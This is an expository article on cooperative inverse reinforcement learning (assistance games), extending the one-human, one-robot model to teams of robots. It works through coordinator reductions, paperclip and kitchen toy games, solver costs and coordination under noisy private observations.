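# Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Several Robots and One Human

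## The game with one robot and one human

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward the same goal, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to pursue what the people around it value. Later authors often call it an assistance game. The two players are a human and a robot, where "robot" means any artificial agent, with or without a body.

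When several robots help one person, each robot has to learn the same hidden goal and coordinate its actions with hers and those of the other robots. This larger problem takes its definitions and much of its difficulty from the two-player game.

### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to every combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what an agent has observed so far. A policy's value is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value.

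The difficulty of planning depends on what the agent can observe. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the full state of the world before each action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations related to the state, so it maintains a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe, and updates it as new evidence arrives. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) extended the POMDP to teams. In a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents share one reward, but each must act on its own history of observations. A solution is a joint policy, with one rule for choosing actions per agent, that maximizes the team's expected reward.

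Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns planning around: it starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. In its Bayesian form the rule is short. Write θ for the unknown parameter that fixes the reward function and b(θ) for the observer's belief about it. After the person takes action a in state s,

new b(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) · b(θ),

where P(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with parameter θ would choose a in s. That probability is a model of the person, and the inference is only as good as the model. Standard IRL supposes that she pursues her reward efficiently and takes no notice of being watched.

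Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL alone to align a robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is valuable and want some for itself. Making the robot's objective the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, avoids this. The second, deeper flaw is that standard IRL leaves no room for teaching. Making coffee efficiently while the robot passively watches is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would slow down, show where the spare supplies are and let the learner try.

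### The definition and one round of play

The remedy was to make the learning part of a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple, M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of the next state given the present state and both actions.
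- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, of which only the human observes the true one, θ.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution from which the first state and θ come.
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

The game begins with a draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, which gives the robot a prior over θ, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions. They then receive the same reward and observe each other's actions, and the state changes according to T. The value of θ stays fixed throughout. The robot's policy depends on a history that does not include rewards, so the robot must infer θ from the human's actions.

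Later versions vary the order of moves within a round. The most recent restatement, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), has the human move first and the robot respond after seeing that move. As before, only one player knows θ, and both observe everything else.

The shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, although the definition of the game requires neither. A robot that knows more about θ earns more reward, and the human gains equally.

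### How a coordinator simplifies the game

The two players share a reward but have different information, so finding the best pair of policies is a Dec-POMDP problem. Solving a Dec-POMDP probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. CIRL games avoid this worst case because very little of the information in them is private.

A method from control theory avoids this difficulty. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) replaces a team of decision-makers with a single imagined coordinator who sees only the information they all share. Because the right action for a team member may depend on something only that member knows, the coordinator gives each member a prescription, a rule of the form "if your private information is this, do that". The coordinator chooses all the prescriptions, so methods for single-agent POMDPs apply.

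In their smallest example, two controllers see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and each then picks an action. Every quantity takes one of two values. A strategy must name an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 16² = 256. The coordinator handles each value of the common signal separately and compares 2² × 2² = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it compares 32 pairs in all instead of 256.

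In a CIRL game, the coordinator sees the states and both players' past actions. The human's only private information is θ, so her prescription is a map from Θ to A_H, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The robot has no private information, so its prescription is an action. Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so the state of the coordinator's POMDP is the pair (s, θ), and there are |S| · |Θ| possible states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the state would also have to include every agent's private observation history, which grows with each step.

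Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of policies in the original game, this POMDP has a policy with the same reward. Because the coordinator sees exactly what the robot sees, the two have the same belief about θ. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is a sufficient statistic for the history.

The reduction to a POMDP also avoids an infinite regress, in which the robot forms a belief about the human's goal, the human needs a belief about that belief to predict the robot, the robot then needs a belief about the human's belief, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) points out that this works provided that both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. These assumptions are strong when one of the players is a person.

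### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the 2016 paper shows why a human who knows that the robot is learning should behave differently from one who works alone. The game lasts two turns. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ.

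The robot moves last, so it has nothing more to learn. Because the reward is linear in θ, it can act as if θ were m, the mean of its belief. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever m is. The robot's best choice is staples when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and fifty of each in between.

If the human acts as if alone, she considers only the reward for what she makes herself, which is 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 2θ for two paperclips and 1 for one of each. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above, so one of each is a best choice only at θ = 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with mean 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

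Now let her take the robot's reaction into account. Two staples from her bring 90 more from the robot, for a total of 92(1 − θ). One of each brings 50 of each, for a total of 51. She is indifferent at the value a where

92(1 − a) = 51, so a = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, the upper threshold solves 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The optimal human makes one of each for every θ between the two thresholds, while a human who acts as if alone does so at only one value of θ.

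When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1, so making one of each lowers the value of her own production by 0.02. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, and after seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore raises the value of the robot's production by 4.1.

The robot's responses do not have to change. If the human makes two staples under the new policy, θ lies below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still the robot's best reply. If the human chooses the mixture, θ lies in a range centred on 0.5, and making 50 of each is still best. Neither player can then improve by changing policy alone. The gain is slight. Averaged over the uniform prior, it is 25/92, or about 0.27, on an expected total of 69, according to a calculation added here for illustration. The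 example still proves that expert demonstration can be suboptimal.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that the point carries over to a richer task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting place. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A demonstrator who chose her route partly to teach the robot visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the instructive routes gave the robot a significantly better estimate of the reward and a significantly better policy.

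### Literal and pragmatic readings

The human who makes one of each at θ = 0.49 is a pedagogic human, meaning that she chooses her actions partly to teach the robot. A literal robot interprets her actions as if she were acting alone, as standard IRL does, while a pragmatic robot interprets them as deliberate teaching. With paperclips and staples, both kinds of robot make the same things. In other games they often act differently, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which the difference decides the outcome.

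A human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Let b be the robot's prior probability for shape A, and suppose the human places her block at the side. A person working alone toward A would always do this, and one working toward B would do it half the time, since either placement would suit her. By Bayes' rule the literal robot's belief in A rises to

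b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If the human had placed her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and also completed B. No move gets a human who wants A that shape, however rational the robot assumes she is.

The pragmatic robot reasons one level further. A human who wants B and knows that the robot is watching does better to place her block on top, because that placement rules out A and even a slightly erratic literal robot will probably respond correctly. A human who wants A does better to place it at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore interprets a block at the side as A and a block on top as B. As the human approaches perfect rationality, the robot's belief after one move approaches certainty, for any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

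Fisac and colleagues measured the advantage in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. Their human was noisily rational, meaning she chose better actions more often than worse ones, with a coefficient β that sets how much more often. At β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% for standard IRL. At β = 1, her choices were so noisy that they conveyed little about which dish she wanted, and the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

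It also requires that the robot be right about who is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake costs more, reading a pedagogic human literally or reading a literal human as a teacher. (They call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic".) Write U(human, robot) for the team's payoff. Their proof takes three steps:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

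The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. A robot that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one therefore never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake. Data from 60 people who gave demonstrations in grid worlds supported this. Surprisingly, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately even when the people were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Real teachers do not follow the model of teaching closely enough for the pragmatic robot to benefit from it.

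Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even when the robot's model of her is inaccurate. Their block example supports this claim in cases where the literal robot ignores every available signal. It does not affect Milli and Dragan's inequality, which compares payoffs when the human is actually literal.

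### Computing the best joint policy

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but many actions. At each step, the coordinator picks a robot action and a prescription for the human, which assigns a human action to every possible θ. There are |A_H|^|Θ| prescriptions, so the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| actions. With three actions per player and six possible goals, that is 3⁶ · 3 = 2,187 actions at every step. Exact POMDP methods take time exponential in the number of actions.

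Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponent. They start from value iteration, a standard method that builds conditional plans for the robot by working backward from the end of the game. A plan σ consists of an action to take now, a_R, and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. For every plan, the method stores a list of values α_σ(s), one for each hidden state, where s now stands for the world state and θ together. The Bellman update computes these values from those one step later.

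The human knows the hidden state, and while the planner evaluates a plan it already has the robot's reaction to each of her actions in hand. So it can work out directly what she would do:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The maximum replaces the search through prescriptions. Nothing is lost, because once the robot's plan is fixed, what she does under one value of θ has no effect on the payoff under another, and the best prescription is just the best action for each θ taken separately. With three actions and six goals the planner makes 18 evaluations of her options where it would otherwise compare 729 prescriptions. Its own action set shrinks to |A_R|. Malik and colleagues proved that the policy remains optimal and that each step of value iteration gets cheaper by a factor of order |A_H|^|Θ|.

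With the same technique, the planner no longer has to assume that the human is perfectly rational. It can replace the maximum over action values with any rule that gives the probability of her actions from their values, such as the noisy rationality model of Fisac and colleagues. The human may then make mistakes, as long as the rule correctly describes how she makes them.

The test was a cooking game with two ingredients, in which each player could prepare one unit of an ingredient per step or do nothing. The computing times, in seconds, are those that Malik and colleagues reported in 2018:

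| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Adding ingredients slows computation more than adding recipes does, because it enlarges the robot's action set as well as the human's. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

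In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. Under standard IRL, a human who wants soup may begin with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may begin with meat or bread. Because these choices overlap, the robot can remain unsure what she wants after her first move. Across the games tested, the IRL pair failed up to half the time. In the CIRL solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, since she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup. The CIRL pair prepared the right recipe every time.

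Choosing bread would have distinguished the two recipes as well as waiting did, because the person who wants soup always starts with tomatoes. The robot can infer the recipe from the wait because the solver computed the human's and the robot's policies together. A person who had never seen the solution might wait for some other reason.

Malik and colleagues tested such mismatches in simulation, with three ingredients and four recipes. Success depended mostly on the human's behaviour and less on the robot's training. Averaged across four kinds of robot, the pair succeeded 94% of the time when the human was rational and followed the CIRL solution, and 70% of the time when she was rational but acted as if alone. Robots trained to model a rational CIRL human and those trained to model a rational IRL human both averaged about 76% across the different humans. In a pilot study with 12 people, the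 CIRL robot did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08) but clearly better with five recipes, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. The experimenters had told the participants which robot expected to be taught, so the pilot shows little about how people treat a robot they know nothing about.

Later work has gone well beyond the 2018 timings, mostly by giving up an exact joint solution. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They fixed a model of the human and learned an approximate best response to it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the solution exact but restrict the class of games. When every goal has its own signal and no signal carries a penalty, as with the blocks, one round of pragmatic reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|.

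In general the game stays hard even with a single robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the two players repeat a one-round game many times while the human's preference may change. It gives efficient learning rules whose total reward approaches at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two complexity classes that most computer scientists think is false. This is consistent with the modified Bellman update, which removes the prescriptions for the human. The robot's plans still need a reaction to each of her possible actions, and there are |A_R|^|A_H| ways to choose those reactions for a single round.

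### What the game takes for granted

The coordinator reduction rests on four assumptions, and each comes under strain when more robots join.

The single robot has to fit its actions only to the human's, and the players have to track only one belief about θ, the robot's.

Both players know the common prior, P₀, so the human can work out what the robot believes at the start and choose a signal that will move that belief where she wants it. If the robot started with a different belief, a signal chosen this way might not have the effect she wants.

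Both players observe the world state and each other's actions, so θ is the only private information in the game. The human can also follow the robot's belief from step to step, because she sees all the evidence the robot sees and knows how the robot interprets it.

Finally, the players have agreed on a joint policy before the human learns θ. The agreement covers what each player will do and what the human's actions will mean. If several joint policies are equally good, the players have also agreed which one to follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming both players to follow one coordinated policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they left it to future research to work out how two independent players might arrive at such a policy.

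## Theory: several robots that all see the same things

Most of the game's definition stays the same when the human has five robots instead of one. She still has one goal, which only she knows. If every robot sees everything the others see, the game still reduces to a POMDP, and the team is mathematically one robot with a great many possible actions. The planner has more to compute, and the human has to choose her signals with the whole team in mind.

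### The definition with n robots

Number the robots 1 to n. The game becomes

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_1, …, A_n}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩,

where S, Θ, P₀ and γ mean what they did with one robot. Three parts change:

- The human keeps one set of actions, A_H, and each robot i has its own set, A_i. The robots may differ, so that one has an arm and another only wheels.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_1, …, a_n), the probability of the next state, depends on what all the players do.
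- R(s, a_H, a_1, …, a_n; θ) is a single reward for the whole team.

The reward depends on the combination of actions. For example, two robots that both fetch the salt may get no more reward than one would, while two robots that lift a table from opposite ends may get a reward that neither could get alone.

The human takes one action per step. She can address one robot separately only if her action set A_H contains an action for that, such as pointing at it. When all robots observe the same states and actions, the other robots see that action too.

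Research on controlling teams of robots often starts from a similar model. *ICCO* (2025), a method for directing several robots through language, models the team as a Dec-POMDP whose joint action combines one action from each robot. Its reward depends only on the state and the joint action, with no parameter that a human knows and the robots must infer. Each robot also receives its own local observation, so the robots do not, in general, all see the same things.

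### The SCHooL project

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to build a theory of this kind in a project called SCHooL (Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning), which ran from September 2017 to August 2021. Ken Goldberg worked on it with Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, who had co-written the 2016 CIRL paper. The budget was $1,374,893, according to the grants database Grantome. In the award abstract, the group proposed a framework in which several humans and several networked robots, working in different places, would maximize "a collective set of reward functions".

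*SCHooL*, an April 2021 project poster by Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues, describes CIRL as an n-player cooperative Markov game in which only the humans observe the reward parameters. The robots learn those parameters by querying the humans and observing what other robots do, while the humans gradually learn to convey what they want. One human with n robots is a special case of this game.

The first of the project's four objectives was to formalize this framework. The others were to learn visual features and reward functions that robots could share, to break long tasks into subtasks, and to model what each robot can do and what it believes the human intends. The test task was to keep surfaces such as desks and workbenches clear. In the project's example of teaching, a robot removes an object and the human puts it back to show that it should stay.

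The presentations in the CPS-VO archive define CIRL sometimes for two players and sometimes for n. A July 2020 talk, *Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL)*, does both on separate slides. The poster that Goldberg and colleagues presented in August 2020 has two players. So does the formal definition in their May 2021 slides, which they used a month after the n-player poster.

Goldberg and colleagues listed three main results: a reformulation of AI around human objectives that the machine cannot fully observe, models of human irrationality in reward inference, and work on how people can control fleets of robots. They also listed results on intrinsic motivation and on transferring what robots learn in simulation to real machines. Neither the list nor the publications they selected for the poster include an algorithm for the n-player game. In this project, they therefore stated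 the problem and did some work on parts of it.

Most later research on assistance games has kept to two players. Laidlaw and colleagues, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac all study one human and one assistant.

Researchers who have added players have tended to add humans. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied one robot acting for N people whose payoffs may differ widely. A person may gain by misleading the robot about what she wants, so the impossibility theorems of voting theory become relevant. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) also listed systems that act on behalf of several people, or principals, as a direction for future work. Adding robots creates no such conflict of interest, because every player receives the same reward.

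### Why the team is equivalent to one robot

The two-player proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on what each player knows, and it extends in a few steps to several robots that all see the same things. They state it only for one robot, so the extension here is an illustration.

The human's private information is still θ. No robot has any private information, because the others have seen every state and action that it has seen. The coordinator therefore chooses one prescription for the human and one action for each robot. The hidden state of its POMDP is still the pair (s, θ), so the POMDP has |S| · |Θ| states regardless of the number of robots.

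The robots also hold the same belief at every step, because they all start from the prior in P₀ and apply the same Bayesian update to the same evidence. When the human acts, each robot updates its belief using the probability of her action under the agreed joint policy.

When all the robots see the same things, a robot learns nothing about θ from another robot's action. The action depends only on what everyone has already seen, so the other robots could have predicted it. In the SCHooL poster, robots learn partly from other robots' actions, which can help only when the acting robot has seen something the observing robot missed.

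We can replace the team with a single robot whose action is a list (a_1, …, a_n), with one entry for each team member. Its action set is the product A_1 × … × A_n. This combined robot can follow any joint policy of the team, since it sees everything the team sees. Conversely, the team can follow any deterministic policy of the combined robot, because each member can work out the full list from the shared history and carry out its own entry. The robots don't need to exchange messages, since they all do the same calculation on the same data.

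The combined robot has one ability that the team lacks, which is to choose between two lists by tossing a coin. Separate robots could do this only if they all saw the coin. But with finitely many states and actions, the coordinator's POMDP has an optimal policy that needs no coin tosses, so the team can achieve the same maximum reward as the combined robot.

Some optimal joint policy therefore depends only on the state, the common belief and, for the human, θ. The human has one belief to track, as with one robot. All n + 1 players are now assumed to have agreed on a joint policy beforehand, and the robots must also choose the same policy when several are equally good.

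### What each extra robot costs

The number of hidden states does not depend on the number of robots, n, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with n. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues with three ingredients and four possible recipes, each player has four actions per step. The human has 4⁴ = 256 prescriptions and the n robots have 4ⁿ joint actions, so the coordinator chooses among 256 · 4ⁿ actions.

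| Robots | Coordinator's actions, standard reduction | Planner's actions after the modified update | Ways to react to the human's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4 | 256 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 262,144 | 1,024 | about 1.1 trillion |

The modified Bellman update also works for a team of robots because the human still knows the full state and the planner still has access to the team's reaction to each of her actions. For a team of any size, it removes the factor of 256 from the planner's number of actions but leaves the factor of 4ⁿ. With the modified update, the planner has as many actions for five robots as it has for one robot without it.

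The last column counts the ways to assign a joint action to each of the human's four possible moves. A plan that looks one step ahead must contain such an assignment, so the number of candidate plans grows much faster than the number of actions. A good solver discards most candidates, but it still has to generate them or find a way to rule them out.

In the 2018 timings, the smallest game on which the standard method ran out of memory gave the coordinator 3⁴ · 3 = 243 actions. As a rough comparison, a planner for five robots has 1,024 actions even after the update. The one-round method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac takes time proportional to the number of robot actions, so in the games to which it applies, it would take 256 times as long with five robots as with one.

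Approximate methods postpone the problem. Malik and colleagues also adapted POMCP, a solver that estimates the value of plans from random simulations instead of listing every plan. They compared their version with the original and with FV-POMCP, a solver designed for teams whose members can all observe one another's behaviour. In games with four ingredients and four recipes, where a perfect score was 1, the adapted solver averaged 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, FV-POMCP 0.51 and the original 0.43. Only the adapted solver could handle games with six or seven ingredients within that number of simulations.

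Those tests used one robot, which had eight actions when there were seven ingredients. Two robots with four actions each already have 16 joint actions. The experiments show that the update helps both exact and approximate solvers, but not how well it would scale to several robots.

The robots don't have to search the whole product set if they act only once, at the end of the game, and the reward is a sum with a separate term for each robot's action. Each robot can then choose the best action for its own term, given the common belief. Five robots with four actions each would evaluate 20 actions in total instead of 1,024 combinations. The paperclip game meets both conditions.

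### Paperclips with k robots

In a multi-robot version of the paperclip game, k smaller robots replace the single robot. Each has one-tenth of the original robot's capacity, so it makes 9 staples, 9 paperclips or 5 of each. The other rules stay the same. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and all the robots see the human's choice.

If she makes two staples, every robot makes staples, and the total is worth (2 + 9k)(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, every robot makes 5 of each, and the total is worth 1 + 5k whatever θ is. She is indifferent at the value a where

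(2 + 9k)(1 − a) = 1 + 5k, so a = (1 + 4k) / (2 + 9k).

With one small robot the threshold is 5/11, or about 0.455. With ten it is 41/92, the value in Hadfield-Menell's proof for the original robot. The values match even though ten small robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions and the original robot has three, because the extra combinations are never better. For example, five robots making staples and five making paperclips would produce 45 of each, while ten robots that each make both would produce 50 of each.

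The formula also shows how the human's teaching changes as the team grows. The gain in the table is how much the expected reward increases when she accounts for the robots' reaction instead of acting as if alone. It equals k² / (4(2 + 9k)), by a calculation added here for illustration.

| Small robots | Threshold for making two staples | Expected reward if she acts as if alone | Gain from teaching |
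|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 8.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 69 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.445 | 676.5 | 2.77 |

Without any robots the threshold would be 0.5, so the first robot causes most of the shift. As k grows, the threshold approaches 4/9, the point where a robot that knew θ would switch from staples to the mixture. The human's own two items then contribute very little to the total reward, and she chooses them almost entirely to inform the robots about θ.

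She always sacrifices less than one-ninth of a unit of reward by making one of each. The sacrifice is largest at the threshold, where it equals k / (2 + 9k). The gain grows with the size of the team because one signal teaches every robot at once, but it is at most about 0.4% of the total. The example shows how the incentive to teach depends on team size, but its numbers don't indicate how large the benefit would be in a realistic task.

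### A kitchen where the robots depend on each other

In the paperclip game no robot can spoil another's work. A second toy game, also an illustration, makes the robots depend on each other completely. Its rules are these:

- There are two possible meals, A and B, and the human wants each with probability 1/2. Only she knows which.
- Each meal consists of n different items, and the two meals have no items in common.
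- The human signals one of the meals.
- The n robots then act at the same moment, and each adds one item of its choice.
- The team earns 1 if the wanted meal is complete and 0 otherwise.

In the shared view, the best joint policy is for the human to signal the meal she wants and for robot i to add item i of that meal. The team earns 1 every time, whatever n is. The combined robot would do the same by adding all n items in one action.

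Without a signal, the team does best by settling on one meal in advance, which succeeds half the time. If each robot tossed its own coin to choose a meal, all n robots would choose the wanted one with probability (1/2)ⁿ, or 1 in 32 for five robots. The robots are equally uncertain about θ in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether they act on a common plan.

Unlike in the paperclip game, the robots' actions in this game can't be chosen separately, because an item's value depends on what all the other robots add. With n robots, there are 2n items to choose from, so five robots have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions. Only 120 of these complete a given meal, one for each way of assigning its five items to the five robots.

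### One instruction problem or many?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger argued that one person directing many AI systems is a problem in its own right. They call this arrangement single/multi delegation, with the number of humans given first. The human can also be an institution, if it is united enough for a machine to model it as one person. They worried that systems serving even a single person could fail to coordinate and so produce dangerous side effects, such as pollution or runaway use of resources.

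They count units as several systems if the units are operationally separate, meaning that each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but only relatively slow connections to other units. They argue that instructing N such units "does not reduce" to instructing N systems that each serve the human on their own, because the units also need a way to avoid interfering with one another's work.

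The kitchen game supports them, even though its robots share everything they see. Suppose each of five robots plays its own two-player game with the human, as if the others did not exist. A robot that adds one item can never complete a five-item meal, so it has no reason to prefer any item to another. Suppose the designer instead rewards each robot for adding any item of the wanted meal. All five now learn which meal the human wants and choose a suitable item, but if they all choose the same one, the team earns nothing even though each robot has solved its own learning problem perfectly.

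The paperclip game also supports the argument. Its robots cannot interfere with one another, so splitting the problem does not harm their choices, but it can lead the human to choose wrongly. Let θ be 0.45, so that a staple is worth 0.55. With one small robot, making two staples leads to a total of 11 × 0.55 = 6.05 and making one of each leads to 6, so she should make staples. With ten robots the totals are 92 × 0.55 = 50.6 and 51, so she should make one of each. If she solved the one-robot game separately for each of the ten, she would wrongly make staples, because she would miss that she gives up some of her own production only once while all ten robots learn from it.

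Critch and Krueger also warn against the opposite simplification, treating the whole group as a single agent. They say this would leave out the mathematical and computational difficulty of balancing each unit's autonomy against the group's performance, and the task of dividing up responsibilities. Their warning seems to conflict with the shared-view result, in which the team is exactly equivalent to one robot.

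The warning and the equivalence conflict less than they seem to. In the combined robot, dividing up responsibilities is part of choosing a joint action, and the difficulty remains as the factor of 4ⁿ. The equivalence also requires every robot to know, at every step, the state of the world and what every other player did. Reporting actions may take little communication, since two bits can identify one of four actions. Keeping every robot informed about the full state of a house or a warehouse takes far more, and slow connections between units are part of operational separation. The warning therefore applies to many real teams, while the equivalence describes the special case in which the robots share everything relevant.

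The n-robot game does address one concern in the report. Critch and Krueger thought that methods for learning to coordinate might be considerably safer if a human could be one of the coordinating agents, but they found the methods of 2020 poorly suited to this. In a CIRL game the human is a player from the start, and the robots have to account for her behaviour when they plan.

They also suggest adding a separate unit that coordinates the robots and can act only by communicating with them. This unit would be a real machine, unlike the imagined coordinator in the POMDP reduction. When all the robots see the same things, it could not increase the team's reward, because every robot can already work out the joint plan, but it could save them from all repeating the same calculation. When one robot sees something that another misses, the unit can pass that information on and so change what the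 team achieves.

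## Theory: robots that see different things

In a house, one robot may be watching the person while another faces the sink. Each robot then has a private view, so their beliefs about θ can diverge. Each robot also cannot be sure what the others are about to do, and that uncertainty can ruin the team's work even when every robot is fairly well informed about θ.

### Two robots and a noisy signal

The kitchen game shows this with two robots. The rules and agreed roles are as before. Each robot chooses a meal and adds its own item for it, and the team earns 1 only if the meal the human wants, A or B, is complete. But now each robot reads the human's signal through its own sensor, which is right with probability p. The sensors err independently, and the robots cannot talk to each other. The numbers below are illustrative.

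If each robot follows its own reading, the team succeeds only when both readings are right, which has probability p², or 64% at p = 0.8. If robot 1 could pass its reading to robot 2 and both acted on it, the team would succeed whenever that reading was right, or 80% of the time.

The whole gain over the silent robots comes from acting alike, not from better information. Suppose the robots pool their two readings. Both readings are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. They disagree with probability 0.32, in which case the evidence is balanced and any common choice is right half the time. The robots are therefore right with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the same as with one shared reading.

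At p = 0.6, silent robots that follow their own readings succeed 36% of the time, while two robots that always make meal A succeed 50% of the time. Silent robots therefore do best to ignore the human, although each has useful evidence about what she wants. Following the readings is better only when p² is above one half (p above about 0.71). A robot that cooked the whole meal alone would do best to follow any reading more accurate than chance.

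Larger teams need even better sensors. The table gives success rates at p = 0.8.

| Robots | Each follows its own reading | All always make meal A | All follow one shared reading | All pool their readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% | 80% | 98% |

With four or more robots, a silent team does best by ignoring the human. Pooling readings adds information only when there are at least three robots, because a majority can then outvote a single mistaken reading.

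The human can also help by repeating her signal. If she signals three times and each robot goes with the majority of its three readings, each robot is right 89.6% of the time and both are right 80.3% of the time. This makes two silent robots about as accurate as one shared reading. However, it takes three of her actions and works only if the errors are independent from one signal to the next, which they are not if, for example, a cupboard door blocks a robot's camera during all three.

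### What a joint plan has to contain

To allow for private views, the definition of the game also needs a set of possible observations, Ω_i, for each player i, and a function O. This function gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the new state and all the players' actions.

The coordinator from the earlier reduction sees only what all the players see, which may be nothing. It now has to give each robot a rule that assigns an action to every private history the robot might have, rather than a single action. Suppose a robot makes one of two observations at each step and has four actions. After five steps there are 2⁵ = 32 possible histories, so there are 4³² possible rules.

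| Private observations so far | Possible histories | Possible rules for the next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | about 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 32 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
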